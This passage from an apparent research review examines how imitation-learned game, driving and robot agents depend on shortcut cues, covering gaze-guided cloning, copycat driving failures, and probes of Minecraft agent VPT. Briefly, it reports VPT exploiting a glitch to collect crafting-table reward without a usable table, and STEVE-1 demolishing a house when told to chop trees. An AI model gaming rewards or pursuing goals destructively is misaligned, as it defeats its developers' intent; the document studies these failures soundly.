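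Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played its changed version for 15 minutes. The analysis covers 128 people and 15 games. People scored clearly higher on the changed version in 13 games, slightly lower in one and notably lower in another. Most of the agents' scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, whose scores held up best among the learning methods that play from the raw picture, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games.

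The contrast between people and agents is clearest in Freeway, where people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8 when the cars stopped. Three of the agents scored between 31 and 33 in the ordinary game but between 0 and 7 with the cars stopped. Their high scores had not depended on the rule that a chicken can walk across a road with no moving cars.

The human comparison has several weaknesses. Everyone played the changed version last, and nobody played the original twice as a control, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The changes also affected how easy it was to score, so a higher score does not mean that a player acted the same way. A sample instruction page for Freeway stated that all the cars had stopped, which the agents were not told. Blüml and colleagues also chose changes that lowered most agents' scores and that they expected people to handle well, so the results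 show that such failures exist in many games, but not how common they are among simplified games in general.

In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, people's average score rose only from −15.2 to −12.2, and the 95% intervals overlap widely. These players were still losing badly after practice, so they are a poor comparison for an expert agent. Someone who can barely return the ball may not yet have a strategy that a frozen opponent could disrupt.

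People's scores in Ms. Pac-Man show why researchers should measure human responses instead of assuming them. When Blüml and colleagues changed the maze, people's average score fell from 997 to 674. They suggest tiredness as one cause, and say players may also have learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. If so, the people had learned a shortcut too, although their scores fell less than the agents' did.

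*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems with recordings of 32 people learning small grid games. Both the people and the agents saw objects only as colours, with nothing to mark a key or a goal. The people won 75% of the levels they attempted, while the language models that reason in text before acting won between 11% and 65%. Several of these models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but the models needed a median of 45 to 88 steps to win the same level again, compared with 32 for people. Some of the models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one.

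Nobody in this experiment played with the objects' meanings visible, so it cannot show how much either group depended on them. The original researchers had also moved people to the next level after 60 seconds, whereas the agents had to win twice in a row to advance, so Botos and colleagues trimmed the human recordings to fit the agents' rule.

None of the agents in these three game studies learned by cloning human play. Dubey and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning. The studies provide experimental designs and human baselines for testing imitation agents, but no findings about imitation.

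### Where people look

Eye tracking can be done while people demonstrate a task, so it needs no separate experiment. *GABRIL* uses it to train cloned policies. The team recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving, together with the players' gaze. For each frame i, they turned the gaze points into a mask, a map that is bright where the person looked:

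ḡ_i = Σ_j α^|j| N([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}], γ² β^(−2|j|) I)

The sum covers the frame and several frames before and after it. N is a round, blurred spot centred on the gaze point (x, y), and γ sets its width. The Atari experiments used α = 0.7 and β = 0.99, so the spot for a gaze point three frames away has 0.34 times the weight of the current one and is about 3% wider. The sum includes past frames because people remember what they have just seen, and future frames because a person's next glances are likely to land on objects about to become important. The team then scaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

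Training minimises the cloning loss plus a penalty:

L = L_BC + λ L_GP

L_GP is the average squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of activity in the network's last convolutional layer. This penalty, weighted by λ, is small when the network is most active where the person looked. The trained agent doesn't need gaze data to play.

The team also trained and tested agents on a "confounded" version of each game, with the previous action shown on the screen. The indicator is a nuisance cue, like the brake light. For each method and version, the team trained eight networks per game and tested each of them 100 times. These are the average scores in three of the games:

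| Game | Cloning, normal | Cloning, confounded | *GABRIL*, normal | *GABRIL*, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 | 1,123 | 437 |
| Q*bert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 9,306 | 5,840 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 9,177 | 12,759 | 9,166 |

Across all 15 games, gaze training raised scores by an average of 13.0% over plain cloning in the normal versions and 27.1% in the confounded ones. (The paper's headline figure of 179% compares its method's gain with the gains of other methods.) In the driving simulator, the improvement was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

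The larger gain in the confounded games suggests that gaze training makes agents less dependent on the indicator, but it does not remove the dependence. In Demon Attack, the indicator lowered the gaze-trained agents' score by 61%, nearly as much as the 64% drop for the cloned agents. In Q*bert, the drop was much smaller with gaze training, 37% instead of 58%. The method is also not meant to prevent copycats, because a gaze mask marks places in the picture, not moments.

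The main objection to gaze as a human reference is that looking at something is not the same as using it. *GABRIL*'s theoretical argument assumes that gaze depends only on causal cues:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

Here g is the gaze, s is the causal cues, and t and t′ are two settings of everything else. If the assumption held, switching a dashboard light on or off would never move a driver's eyes. The paper acknowledges that even experts get distracted. Because the assumption is about what happens when a cue is changed, a researcher could test it by switching the light while tracking the driver's gaze.

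A record of where people look can also leave out cues they use. *Where we look when we steer* (1994) found that drivers rely particularly on a point on the inside of each bend. They look for it one to two seconds before the bend and return to it throughout. A mask built from their gaze would be bright at that point and darker over the road just in front of the car. Yet Land and Horwood found that drivers also need the near road, which they may see without looking directly at it. Drivers may also steer from memory. In *Steering with the head*, Land and Tatler recorded a racing driver who looked mostly near the inside edges of bends during practice. They expected a driver who knows the track to steer largely from memory and use landmarks mainly for timing. In that case, hiding a stretch of track might barely change his steering, even if he always looked at it.

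Kolff's drivers showed the opposite mismatch. They looked at a part of the screen where no road was visible, but the information came from the strips on either side. A gaze mask would have marked the blank area as important. Gaze is therefore more useful for choosing which cues to edit than for predicting what a person would do after the edit.

Similar caution applies to maps of what an agent attends to. Blüml and colleagues describe Pong agents that use the opponent's paddle to work out the height of the ball. Their maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents seem to follow the game as a person would. Comparing the maps with a person's gaze would not have revealed how the agents use the opponent's paddle, but moving that paddle independently of the ball would.

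### Cues on which people differ

When Dubey and colleagues drew the key as a plain block, 42 of the 120 players (35%) reached it before the door. Neither order is the only human response, so a test that accepted only the majority's order would misclassify those 42 people as unlike humans.

A better test compares proportions. Suppose an agent reaches the disguised key first in 95% of its runs, while only 35% of new players do. The total variation distance between the agent's choices and the players' choices is 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. This large difference suggests that the agent finds the key by a cue that new players did not have, such as its remembered position. An agent that reached the key first in 35% of its runs would match the players as a group, but it might not have explored for the same reasons.

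For a pass-or-fail test, researchers can set limits before they begin, though the exact values are a matter of judgement. They might expect the agent to respond if at least 90% of people do, expect no response if at most 10% do, and otherwise report the proportions without a verdict.

The same group proportion can come from different patterns of individual behavior. If ten drivers each meet the same edit ten times, they might slow down in 50 of the 100 trials. Five drivers may always slow down while the other five never do, or each driver may slow down half the time. An agent that slows down in half of its runs matches the overall figure in both cases, but in the first case it doesn't behave like any of the drivers. Repeated trials with the same people can distinguish the two patterns, although people may learn to expect the edit.

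Small samples make such limits hard to apply. Blüml and colleagues had at least eight people per game. If all eight respond to an edit in the same way, up to about 30% of the wider population could still respond differently, at the usual 5% error level. Scores also varied widely. In the ordinary version of Frostbite, the 95% interval for the average human score ran from 167 to 2,834.

Which people are tested matters as well as how many. The best reference for an imitation agent is its own demonstrators, when they are available, because it learned from them. An agent cloned from a racing driver could reasonably be unaffected when a landmark is hidden, even if a newcomer to the track would need that landmark.

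## Training matched agents with and without a cue

A researcher who can train agents can measure the effect of a cue by training two that differ only in whether they receive it. Both learn from the same recordings with the same network design, and the researcher then compares how they act in closed loop. The researcher doesn't edit either agent's input after training, so neither agent can be responding to artifacts of an edit.

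### The previous action as an extra input

De Haan and colleagues used this design in 2019 on five tasks: MountainCar, the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, and Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. For each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and cloned two agents from recordings of it. One agent also received the previous action, which was drawn as a symbol on the screen in the Atari games and added to the list of input numbers in MountainCar and Hopper. The other agent received the plain screen in the Atari games. In MountainCar and Hopper it received random noise in place of the previous action, so that both agents' lists had the same length.

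Agents trained with and without the cue both reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. With more demonstrations, the agents without the cue approached the expert's reward, while those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the agent with the cue had the lower loss on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played, so a developer who chose by held-out loss would have picked the worse player.

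The researchers added the cue themselves, so it is certainly a nuisance cue. But a test with an artificial symbol shows only that cloned agents can come to depend on such a cue, and gives little evidence of how often they do so in practice. For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang and colleagues (2019) trained driving agents in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The agents received an overhead view of the road, either with or without the car's own past positions.

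| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The agent with past positions predicted the recordings better but drove worse on every measure. The difference in collisions is too small relative to the spread to give much confidence, but the distances differ in the same direction. The comparison does not show how the past positions made the driving worse. The agent may have copied its own recent motion, or its small errors may have led to sequences of past positions unlike any expert's, which the network then handled badly.

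### One network for every combination of inputs

Training a separate agent for each combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since n inputs allow 2^n combinations. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to cover them all:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of n inputs, and the mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets the dropped inputs to zero, and the square brackets join the result to the mask. MountainCar's three inputs are the car's position, its velocity and the added previous action. If their values are −0.5, 0.02 and 1, and the mask is (1, 1, 0), the network receives −0.5, 0.02, 0, 1, 1, 0. The last number marks the third input as missing, because its zero could otherwise be a real value.

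During training, they drew a new mask at random for each example, with all masks equally likely, and minimised the usual cloning loss. In MountainCar, each of the eight masks therefore appears in about one eighth of the training examples. With 30 inputs, as in their version of Pong, there are more than a billion masks, and few of them appear in training. The network is still trained extensively on masked inputs, because each entry is missing from about half of the examples.

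The remaining task is to find the mask that keeps the causal cues and drops the others. When the agent can try out policies and receive a reward, the search runs as follows:

1. Give every input a weight of zero, so that all masks are equally likely.
2. Draw a mask G with probability proportional to exp(Σ w_i G_i), let the policy with that mask play one episode and record its total reward.
3. Fit the weights w_i to all the rewards so far by linear regression. An input gets a high weight if episodes that kept it tended to go well.
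4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the most probable mask.

The alternative is to ask the expert. The researchers let a mixture of the masked policies act and select the situations it reaches where the policies disagree most. The expert then states what it would do in those situations, and the search favours the masks whose policies match the expert's answers. In the brake-light example, the selected situations would include a lit brake light on an empty road.

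In MountainCar and Hopper, both searches kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. The search by reward needed tens of episodes. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the agent has reached, needed hundreds of expert answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards.

In the Atari games, a single pixel does not represent a cue, so another network first compressed each screen into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, and the masks applied to those numbers. The agents found by the search by reward performed as well as the agents trained without the symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and better than the agents trained with the symbol in Enduro. To check the result in Pong, the researchers randomised the numbers that the search had dropped and turned the full set of numbers back into pictures. Only the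 symbol changed from picture to picture, while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

The method depends on each input representing a single variable. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 30 episodes of search fell from −137 to −145, and the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The regression also gives each input its own weight, so it cannot represent two inputs as interchangeable.

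The choice of search matters when testing for human-like reasons. Searching by reward finds cues that help an agent succeed, whether or not the demonstrator responded to them. For example, people who walk straight to a princess and end the game early are responding to her, but a search by reward would favour policies that ignore her. Asking the expert comes closer to testing what people respond to, but it did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

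### Past motion in driving

A driving agent can infer what it was just doing from its past positions, without an added symbol. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving on real roads. Its input was a drawn overhead map, with the car's positions over the previous eight seconds marked as a trail of points. They warn that a network can "cheat" by extending this trail. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing down, so it would never stop when driving by itself. To prevent this, they erased the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples.

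The paper offers the stop sign failure as an illustration and did not measure it. All five versions of the policy it compared were trained with erased trails, so there is no matched pair to show the effect of erasing them. The paper tested the final version in simulation, in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign and 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in all of them. A policy that waited to see itself slow down would have driven past the signs, so the test rules out reliance on that cue alone. (With 20 successes out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 5% error level.) However, the final version was not trained by imitation alone, because its training also included artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

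Erasing the trail in half of the examples teaches the network to drive without it, but the trail is present in the other half and throughout real driving, so the network can still extend it. De Haan and colleagues tested this by giving their mask-trained network all of its inputs, including the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, it did better than an ordinary agent given the same cue but clearly worse than the policies their search found. Among the Atari games, mask training helped only in UpNDown.

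The car's speed can reveal the last action too. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained agents to imitate a computer-controlled driver that had access to hidden information about the scene. The agents received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car, such as one at a red light, nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The agents learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had difficulty setting off again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

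The researchers kept the speed input because an agent that sees a single image needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake. They also trained the network to estimate speed from the image. This was meant to make it use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and rely less on the speed reading. Speed is harder than a brake light to classify as a valid or misleading cue, because human drivers also respond to speed. An agent can reasonably use it, but should not treat being stopped as a reason to stay stopped.

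*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that speeding the car up to keep it from getting stuck may make it hit other cars. A comparison that measured only how often agents restart would count driving off into traffic as a success.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, tested whether agents copy their own past actions without altering the agents' inputs. On six simulated robot tasks, they trained agents to imitate an expert from the last two observations, then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. If an agent copies its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's.

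The cloned agents were easier to predict than the experts in all six tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the mean squared error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the clone. In Humanoid, it was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The tasks with the largest gaps also tended to be those where the clone earned the smallest share of the expert's reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, some cloned agents never started to move. These failures are stronger evidence than predictability alone, because cloning can average out random variation in the expert's actions, which would make the clone more predictable even if it copied nothing.

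Their remedy leaves the past observations in the input and is designed to remove the last action from the network's internal features. An opposing network is trained to recover the last action from those features, and the policy is penalised when the opposing network succeeds. The opposing network also receives the correct current action, because otherwise the policy would have to discard everything that the last and current actions have in common, which is most of the information required to act well.

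Two years later, Chuang and colleagues compared these remedies in the CARLA driving simulator. They withheld the car's speed from every agent and again used a program as the demonstrator. The table gives the number of successful drives over 25 routes in four kinds of weather, averaged over three trained agents of each type.

| Agent | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 ± 6.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
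| Current frame and six past frames | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| The same, with past frames dropped at random in training | 70.1 ± 4.0 | 35.6 ± 3.5 |
| Wen and colleagues' opposing network | 58.0 ± 8.0 | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues' design | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 52.0 ± 2.3 |

Here the agents with a history drove much better than those without it, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues had found. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, including the car itself. Yet many of the failures among agents with a history were restart failures, in which the car stopped for an obstacle and stayed there until time ran out. Past frames contain both causal cues, such as the movement of a car ahead, and a nuisance cue, the agent's own last action. Comparing a matched pair measures the combined effect of these cues, which can be positive even when relying on the nuisance cue makes the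 agent drive worse.

The design in the last row is meant to separate the two. One part of the network receives all the frames and learns to predict only how the action changes from one moment to the next, which it cannot do by copying the last action. The policy uses this part's internal features along with the current frame, but training the policy does not change those features. Chuang and colleagues credit the improvement to removing information about the last action, but one of their comparisons weakens that explanation. When they trained the same part to predict the last action, which is the shortcut, the agents still completed 47.0 drives in dense traffic. This preserved 13 of the 18 drives that the full design gained over ordinary cloning with a history. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dividing the network in two.

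### A robot arm without its joint readings

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found a shortcut that depends on position rather than time. Robot arms usually receive camera images and readings of their joint angles or gripper position. The researchers recorded people steering the robots by remote control, always with the table at the same height and the objects in a narrow range of positions. They trained policies with and without the joint or gripper readings, most of them starting from π0, a pretrained robot model.

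In one task, the robot had to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. All the demonstrations used a table 80 centimetres high. The results table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts with an ordinary camera on the wrist. The last column shows the number with two wide-angle cameras instead.

| Table height | With readings | Without readings | Without readings, wide-angle cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
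| 80 cm (as in training) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 17 | 29 |

At the training height, success rates could not distinguish the policy with readings from the one without them. When the table moved by 8 centimetres, the policy with readings failed every time. Across all tasks, removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when the researchers moved objects sideways. Two other kinds of policy showed the same pattern.

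The improvement appeared only when the policy output a movement of the gripper relative to its current position. When the output was a target position or a change in joint angles, policies without readings also scored 0% at new heights and positions. For changes in joint angles, Zhao and colleagues explain that if the table and the gripper are both lower, the camera shows the same picture but the arm is bent differently, so the same change in its joints moves the gripper somewhere else. A policy that outputs changes in joint angles therefore needs the joint readings, which shows that whether an input is a nuisance cue can depend on what the agent has to output.

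More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84, but the policy with readings still succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts at heights of 72 and 90 centimetres.

### Training effects and finished agents

A matched comparison shows how a cue affects training, but not whether a particular trained agent uses it. In the pen task, the policy trained with readings relied on the height reading, even though it was no more successful than the policy trained without readings when the table was at 80 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues showed this by lowering or raising the table and shifting the height reading by the same amount, without changing the policy. It then succeeded in all 30 attempts at both new heights.

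The success of an agent trained without a cue also doesn't show how the matched agent trained with it uses the other inputs. At a table height of 100 centimetres, the policy without readings failed every attempt when it received pictures from a camera above the table, and succeeded in every attempt when trained without that camera. The overhead pictures had therefore become a weakness in the policy without readings, but the policy with readings might have used them differently, or hardly at all.

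Chance differences between training runs also complicate the comparison. Codevilla and colleagues found that agents trained on the same data could drive quite differently depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. In Chuang and colleagues' comparison, the number of successful drives in regular traffic varied by about 11 between training runs for agents with a history. A single pair of agents could easily differ by that much even if the cue had no effect. Repeating the test drives does not help, because it measures the same two agents again.

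Chuang and colleagues therefore also tested the trained agents on edited inputs. They took moments when the car was moving and the agent chose to keep going, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The ordinary agent with a history switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 16.18% for their own design. The researchers report that nothing in these scenes required a stop, and a person who found the car at a standstill on a clear road would set off. The edited input is also less strange than a blacked-out picture, because a stationary car's camera does record the same frame repeatedly. This test gives more direct evidence of copying than any difference in completed routes, and it shows that the new design reduced copying but did not eliminate it.

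### Larger models and more data

Yue and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data but gave every agent the same kinds of input. In under 1% of their recordings of human play, a person took over after an agent got stuck.

They expected network size to matter because deeper networks learned to brake for the obstacle sooner in their toy problem. A network with no non-linear layer could in principle represent the correct rule, but made no progress towards it in training. A network may therefore fail to learn a rule it can represent, and a larger network may avoid a shortcut that a smaller one of the same type learns.

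In commercial games there is no single brake light to switch, so they based a broader score on their test with swapped frames:

score(f) = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

Here o is the original sequence of frames, a is the sequence of past actions, and õ is the sequence of frames after swapping in other scenes from the same game. The researchers divided each sequence into equal stretches and added up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the model's predictions for o and õ at the end of each stretch. A model that only continued its past actions would score zero, because a is the same in both cases.

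They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play, and scored each at the point in training where its loss on test recordings was lowest. The score generally rose with size and data, except with only 30 million frames. The test loss of the largest model also followed a regular curve:

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

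D is the amount of data, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The fitted value of α was 0.2336, so each doubling of the data reduced the loss above L∞ by about 15%.

The results fit the toy problem less well than they first appear to. The 300-million model has 20 layers and the 600-million model only nine, so depth alone cannot account for a score that rises with size. The score also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose swapping the frames reverses two models' predictions, from 90% to 10% for one and from 99% to 1% for the other. Both models' choices depend on the picture, but the first scores 1.76 and the second 4.50. A model that became more confident as it grew would therefore score higher even if it used the picture in the same way.

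Something similar might explain why, as Yue and colleagues report, the score kept rising after the models had begun to overfit and their predictions on new recordings were getting worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million frames. Memorising particular frames makes a model sensitive to the picture, even though people don't play that way.

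The score cannot show whether a model relies on human-like reasons or is only sensitive to changes in the image. Swapping a frame changes the enemies, the walls and the lighting at once, and the divergence does not measure whether the new prediction suits the new scene. The score is also an open-loop measure, and in closed loop the benefits of size were uneven. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored highest, at 37 against 21 to 28 for the others. In a hovercraft race, the four models, from smallest to largest, took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap, though larger models also take longer to compute each action.

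In one maze in the shooting game Quake, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. Without written instructions, the models consistently failed to press all three. With the instruction "press the red button", they succeeded much more often. Yue and colleagues attribute the failure to how little a missed button press changes the match with expert play. The score can therefore miss a mistake that stops the player from opening the door.

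## Changing what a Minecraft agent sees

Researchers can change what a Minecraft agent sees by editing the game, without retraining the agent or altering its network. For example, they can add an item to its inventory or put a villager where a tree trunk should be. Jucys and colleagues made several such changes to test the agent VPT. They describe these trials as anecdotes, not proof of how the agent works, and give counts for only some of them.

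VPT receives the game picture that a human player sees. *RIG* (2025), which introduces another Minecraft agent with a similar set-up, describes a first-person view of 640 by 360 pixels, with a mouse cursor that appears only while the inventory is open. The hotbar, a row of nine slots at the bottom of the screen, shows the items ready to use.

OpenAI first trained the tested version of VPT by imitation, then tuned it by reinforcement learning for over 230,000 hours of game time to make a diamond pickaxe. It very consistently walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. It gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of runs, diamonds in 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. The model trained only by imitation is much less capable. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that this model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

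Reinforcement learning can also produce habits that did not come from human players. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), VPT exploited a glitch that gave it the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one. The results of Jucys and colleagues therefore cannot be attributed to imitation alone. OpenAI released its trained models, so researchers could repeat the trials on the version trained only by imitation to see what reinforcement learning contributed.

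### Changing the agent's items

Jucys and colleagues wanted to know what prompts VPT to make a crafting table. It might do so after chopping for a while, or when it sees the top log of a tree from below. They gave it enough logs for a table at the start of a run. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find trees. They tried to capture this on video, but it took over 500 runs to happen again. In most of the other runs, VPT used the logs for crafting and carried on with its task.

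Two cases in roughly 500 runs is about 0.4%, so the first run was misleading. The usual response resembles a person's, since a player who already has enough wood can start crafting. It also shows that VPT can craft without having just chopped a tree. A stricter test would start the same worlds with and without the logs and compare how soon the agent tries to craft.

In another trial, they gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore would earn 20 times as much reward, but VPT usually starts by chopping a tree. It chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. The 95% interval for how often it would choose the ore is therefore about 9% to 91%.

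The trial added both the pickaxe and the ore, so more runs would narrow this interval but not explain the choice. A player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, so the ore should matter much less to a player without one. Testing the ore with and without the pickaxe would show whether VPT's choice depends on having the right tool.

Jucys and colleagues also report that VPT still performs well when its items are moved to different hotbar slots, or to parts of the inventory that are visible only when the inventory is open. They give no success rates. Since the current frame may not show VPT's tools, they suggest that it uses its memory of earlier frames to identify which stage of the task it has reached. But the surroundings could also provide this information, since an agent deep underground has usually made a pickaxe. To separate these explanations, a researcher could move the items and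 also place the agent somewhere that does not match its stage.

### A villager in place of a tree trunk

Vision networks often recognise objects by features that tend to appear with them, so Jucys and colleagues looked for something that VPT might confuse with a tree. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they quickly ran away and it stopped pursuing them. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, held in place by four invisible barrier blocks, with leaves and logs above. VPT attacked the villager in most runs. In roughly 30% of runs, it punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

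The 30% is therefore how often the agent kills, and it must attack more often than that. Anyone comparing scenes has to choose in advance whether to measure kills or attacks, because an edit could make the agent give up sooner without making it attack less often.

The scene included real logs overhead, which a player might walk up to chop, so the agent's approach does not show that it mistook the villager for a trunk. The barriers also stopped the agent from getting closer to the villager. In one recorded run, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs.

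VPT can behave differently in identical scenes because it samples each action from its probabilities. Jucys and colleagues placed two villagers under leaves, one on each side and equally far away, and ran the scene roughly 100 times. VPT went to each side about half the time. In several runs it ignored both villagers and ran to some trees further away, and in one it turned round and moved away.

Jucys and colleagues also briefly tested STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When they told it to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Houses in Minecraft villages often contain logs, so this may have been a crude way of collecting wood rather than a failure to recognise a house. STEVE-1 is also too closely related to VPT to show how common such behaviour is among agents. The researchers compare themselves to a biology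 lab with a single rat, and note that retraining VPT from different random starting weights might change its response to the villager.

### Wrong goal or mistaken object?

Jucys and colleagues interpret the attack on the villager as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a novel situation competently pursues an unintended goal. If so, VPT might have learned to hit anything upright under leaves, which gathers wood as long as only trunks stand there. A simpler explanation is that VPT was pursuing the intended goal of gathering wood and mistook the villager for a trunk. The researchers' statement that VPT "mistakenly identifies" the villager as a trunk fits this explanation better.

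VPT's next actions also suggest that it mistook the villager for a tree. It normally checks its inventory after attacking a tree, and in one run it did the same after attacking the villager, although the inventory was empty. In the recorded run, it punched the villager for three seconds, about as long as it takes to chop one log. These details count against the possibility that VPT attacked the villager as a creature, as the cloned model already did with animals and zombies before the tuning.

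The evidence from inside the network is mixed. Jucys and colleagues visualised activity in the fifth layer of VPT's image-processing network and saw no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, but compressing the activity into three colour channels could have hidden a difference. Saliency maps suggested that, from a distance, VPT focuses more on a tree's foliage than on its trunk, which may explain why leaves could make a villager look like a tree. When a real tree and the villager were in view together, the maps showed slightly more focus on the tree.

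In a preliminary experiment, VPT could attack only when its probability of attacking was at least 99%. It then left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree. VPT therefore seems to have been less certain about the villager, so the network did not treat the two as identical. Under this restriction, VPT also got stuck trying to dig through grass and could not complete its task.

A researcher could test the two readings by training a small classifier to distinguish villagers from trunks using only VPT's internal activity. If a capable classifier failed, VPT could hardly have recognised the villager. If it succeeded, the result would be harder to interpret, because a network can contain information it does not use to choose actions. The right repair depends on which reading is correct. Better vision would fix the problem if VPT mistook the villager for a trunk, but an agent whose goal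 was to hit anything under leaves would still attack a villager it recognised.

### Separating leaves, colour and stillness

The villager stood under leaves, wore brown and stayed still, and any of these could have contributed to the attack. The paper's appendices include pictures of what parts of the network respond to, saliency maps, and attempts to steer the agent by changing its internal activity, but no trials that vary the three cues separately. Testing every combination of cues, with each one present or absent, takes eight scenes. The table shows which scenes would provoke an attack under three possible rules.

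| Leaves | Brown clothes | Still | Rule: anything under leaves | Rule: anything brown and still | Rule: all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | attack | attack | attack |
| yes | yes | no | attack | – | – |
| yes | no | yes | attack | – | – |
| yes | no | no | attack | – | – |
| no | yes | yes | – | attack | – |
| no | yes | no | – | – | – |
| no | no | yes | – | – | – |
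| no | no | no | – | – | – |

Jucys and colleagues report a killing rate only for the scene in the first row, where all three rules predict an attack. Their observations in ordinary villages suggest that stillness matters, but the villagers there ran away. Stillness may have made the attack easier to continue without making the villager look more like a tree.

In the new design, a moving villager should therefore walk back and forth inside a small pen, where the agent can still reach it. Every scene should have the same barriers and no logs overhead. A further scene with a real tree would show how often VPT attacks wood under these conditions, and another with leaves above empty space would show how often it attacks when there is nothing to hit.

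The analysis needs the results for each scene as well as the averages. Suppose the attack rate is 30% in the scene with all three cues and 5% in each of the other seven. The four scenes with leaves then average 11.25% and the four without average 5%, a difference of 6.25 percentage points. Colour and stillness give the same difference. The averages would suggest that each cue has a small effect of its own, although none has any effect without the other two.

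### How many runs are enough?

A small batch of runs can miss common behaviour. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, tested a small agent cloned from human play of the shooting game Quake. The agent finished the first level in none of 20 runs, so the 95% interval for its true success rate is 0% to 16.1%. With no successes in five runs, the interval would extend to 43.4%. Similarly, if VPT killed no villagers in 20 runs of a new scene, its true killing rate there could still be 16%, more than half its rate in the original scene.

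As an illustration, suppose a researcher wants to distinguish an attack rate of 30% from one of 15%. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition, with a 5% error level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The result is about 121 runs per condition, or 242 in total. Jucys and colleagues say one run takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, so the comparison would take about 60 CPU-hours. Many processors can share the runs in parallel, and a villager test could stop long before the end of a normal game.

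Running each of the eight scenes 121 times would take 968 runs and 242 CPU-hours. If leaves had the same effect whatever the villager wore or did, the researcher could compare the four scenes with leaves to the four without. About 31 runs per scene would then be enough, or 62 CPU-hours in total. Detecting an effect that appears only when all three cues are present would still require 121 runs per scene.

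Testing colour would take less effort in the scene with two villagers. The researcher could dress one villager in brown and the other in white, and swap their sides in half of the runs to cancel any preference for left or right. If colour made no difference, VPT should choose each about equally often. Detecting a 65–35 split would take about 85 runs in which VPT chooses either villager.

### Tests of other screen-based agents

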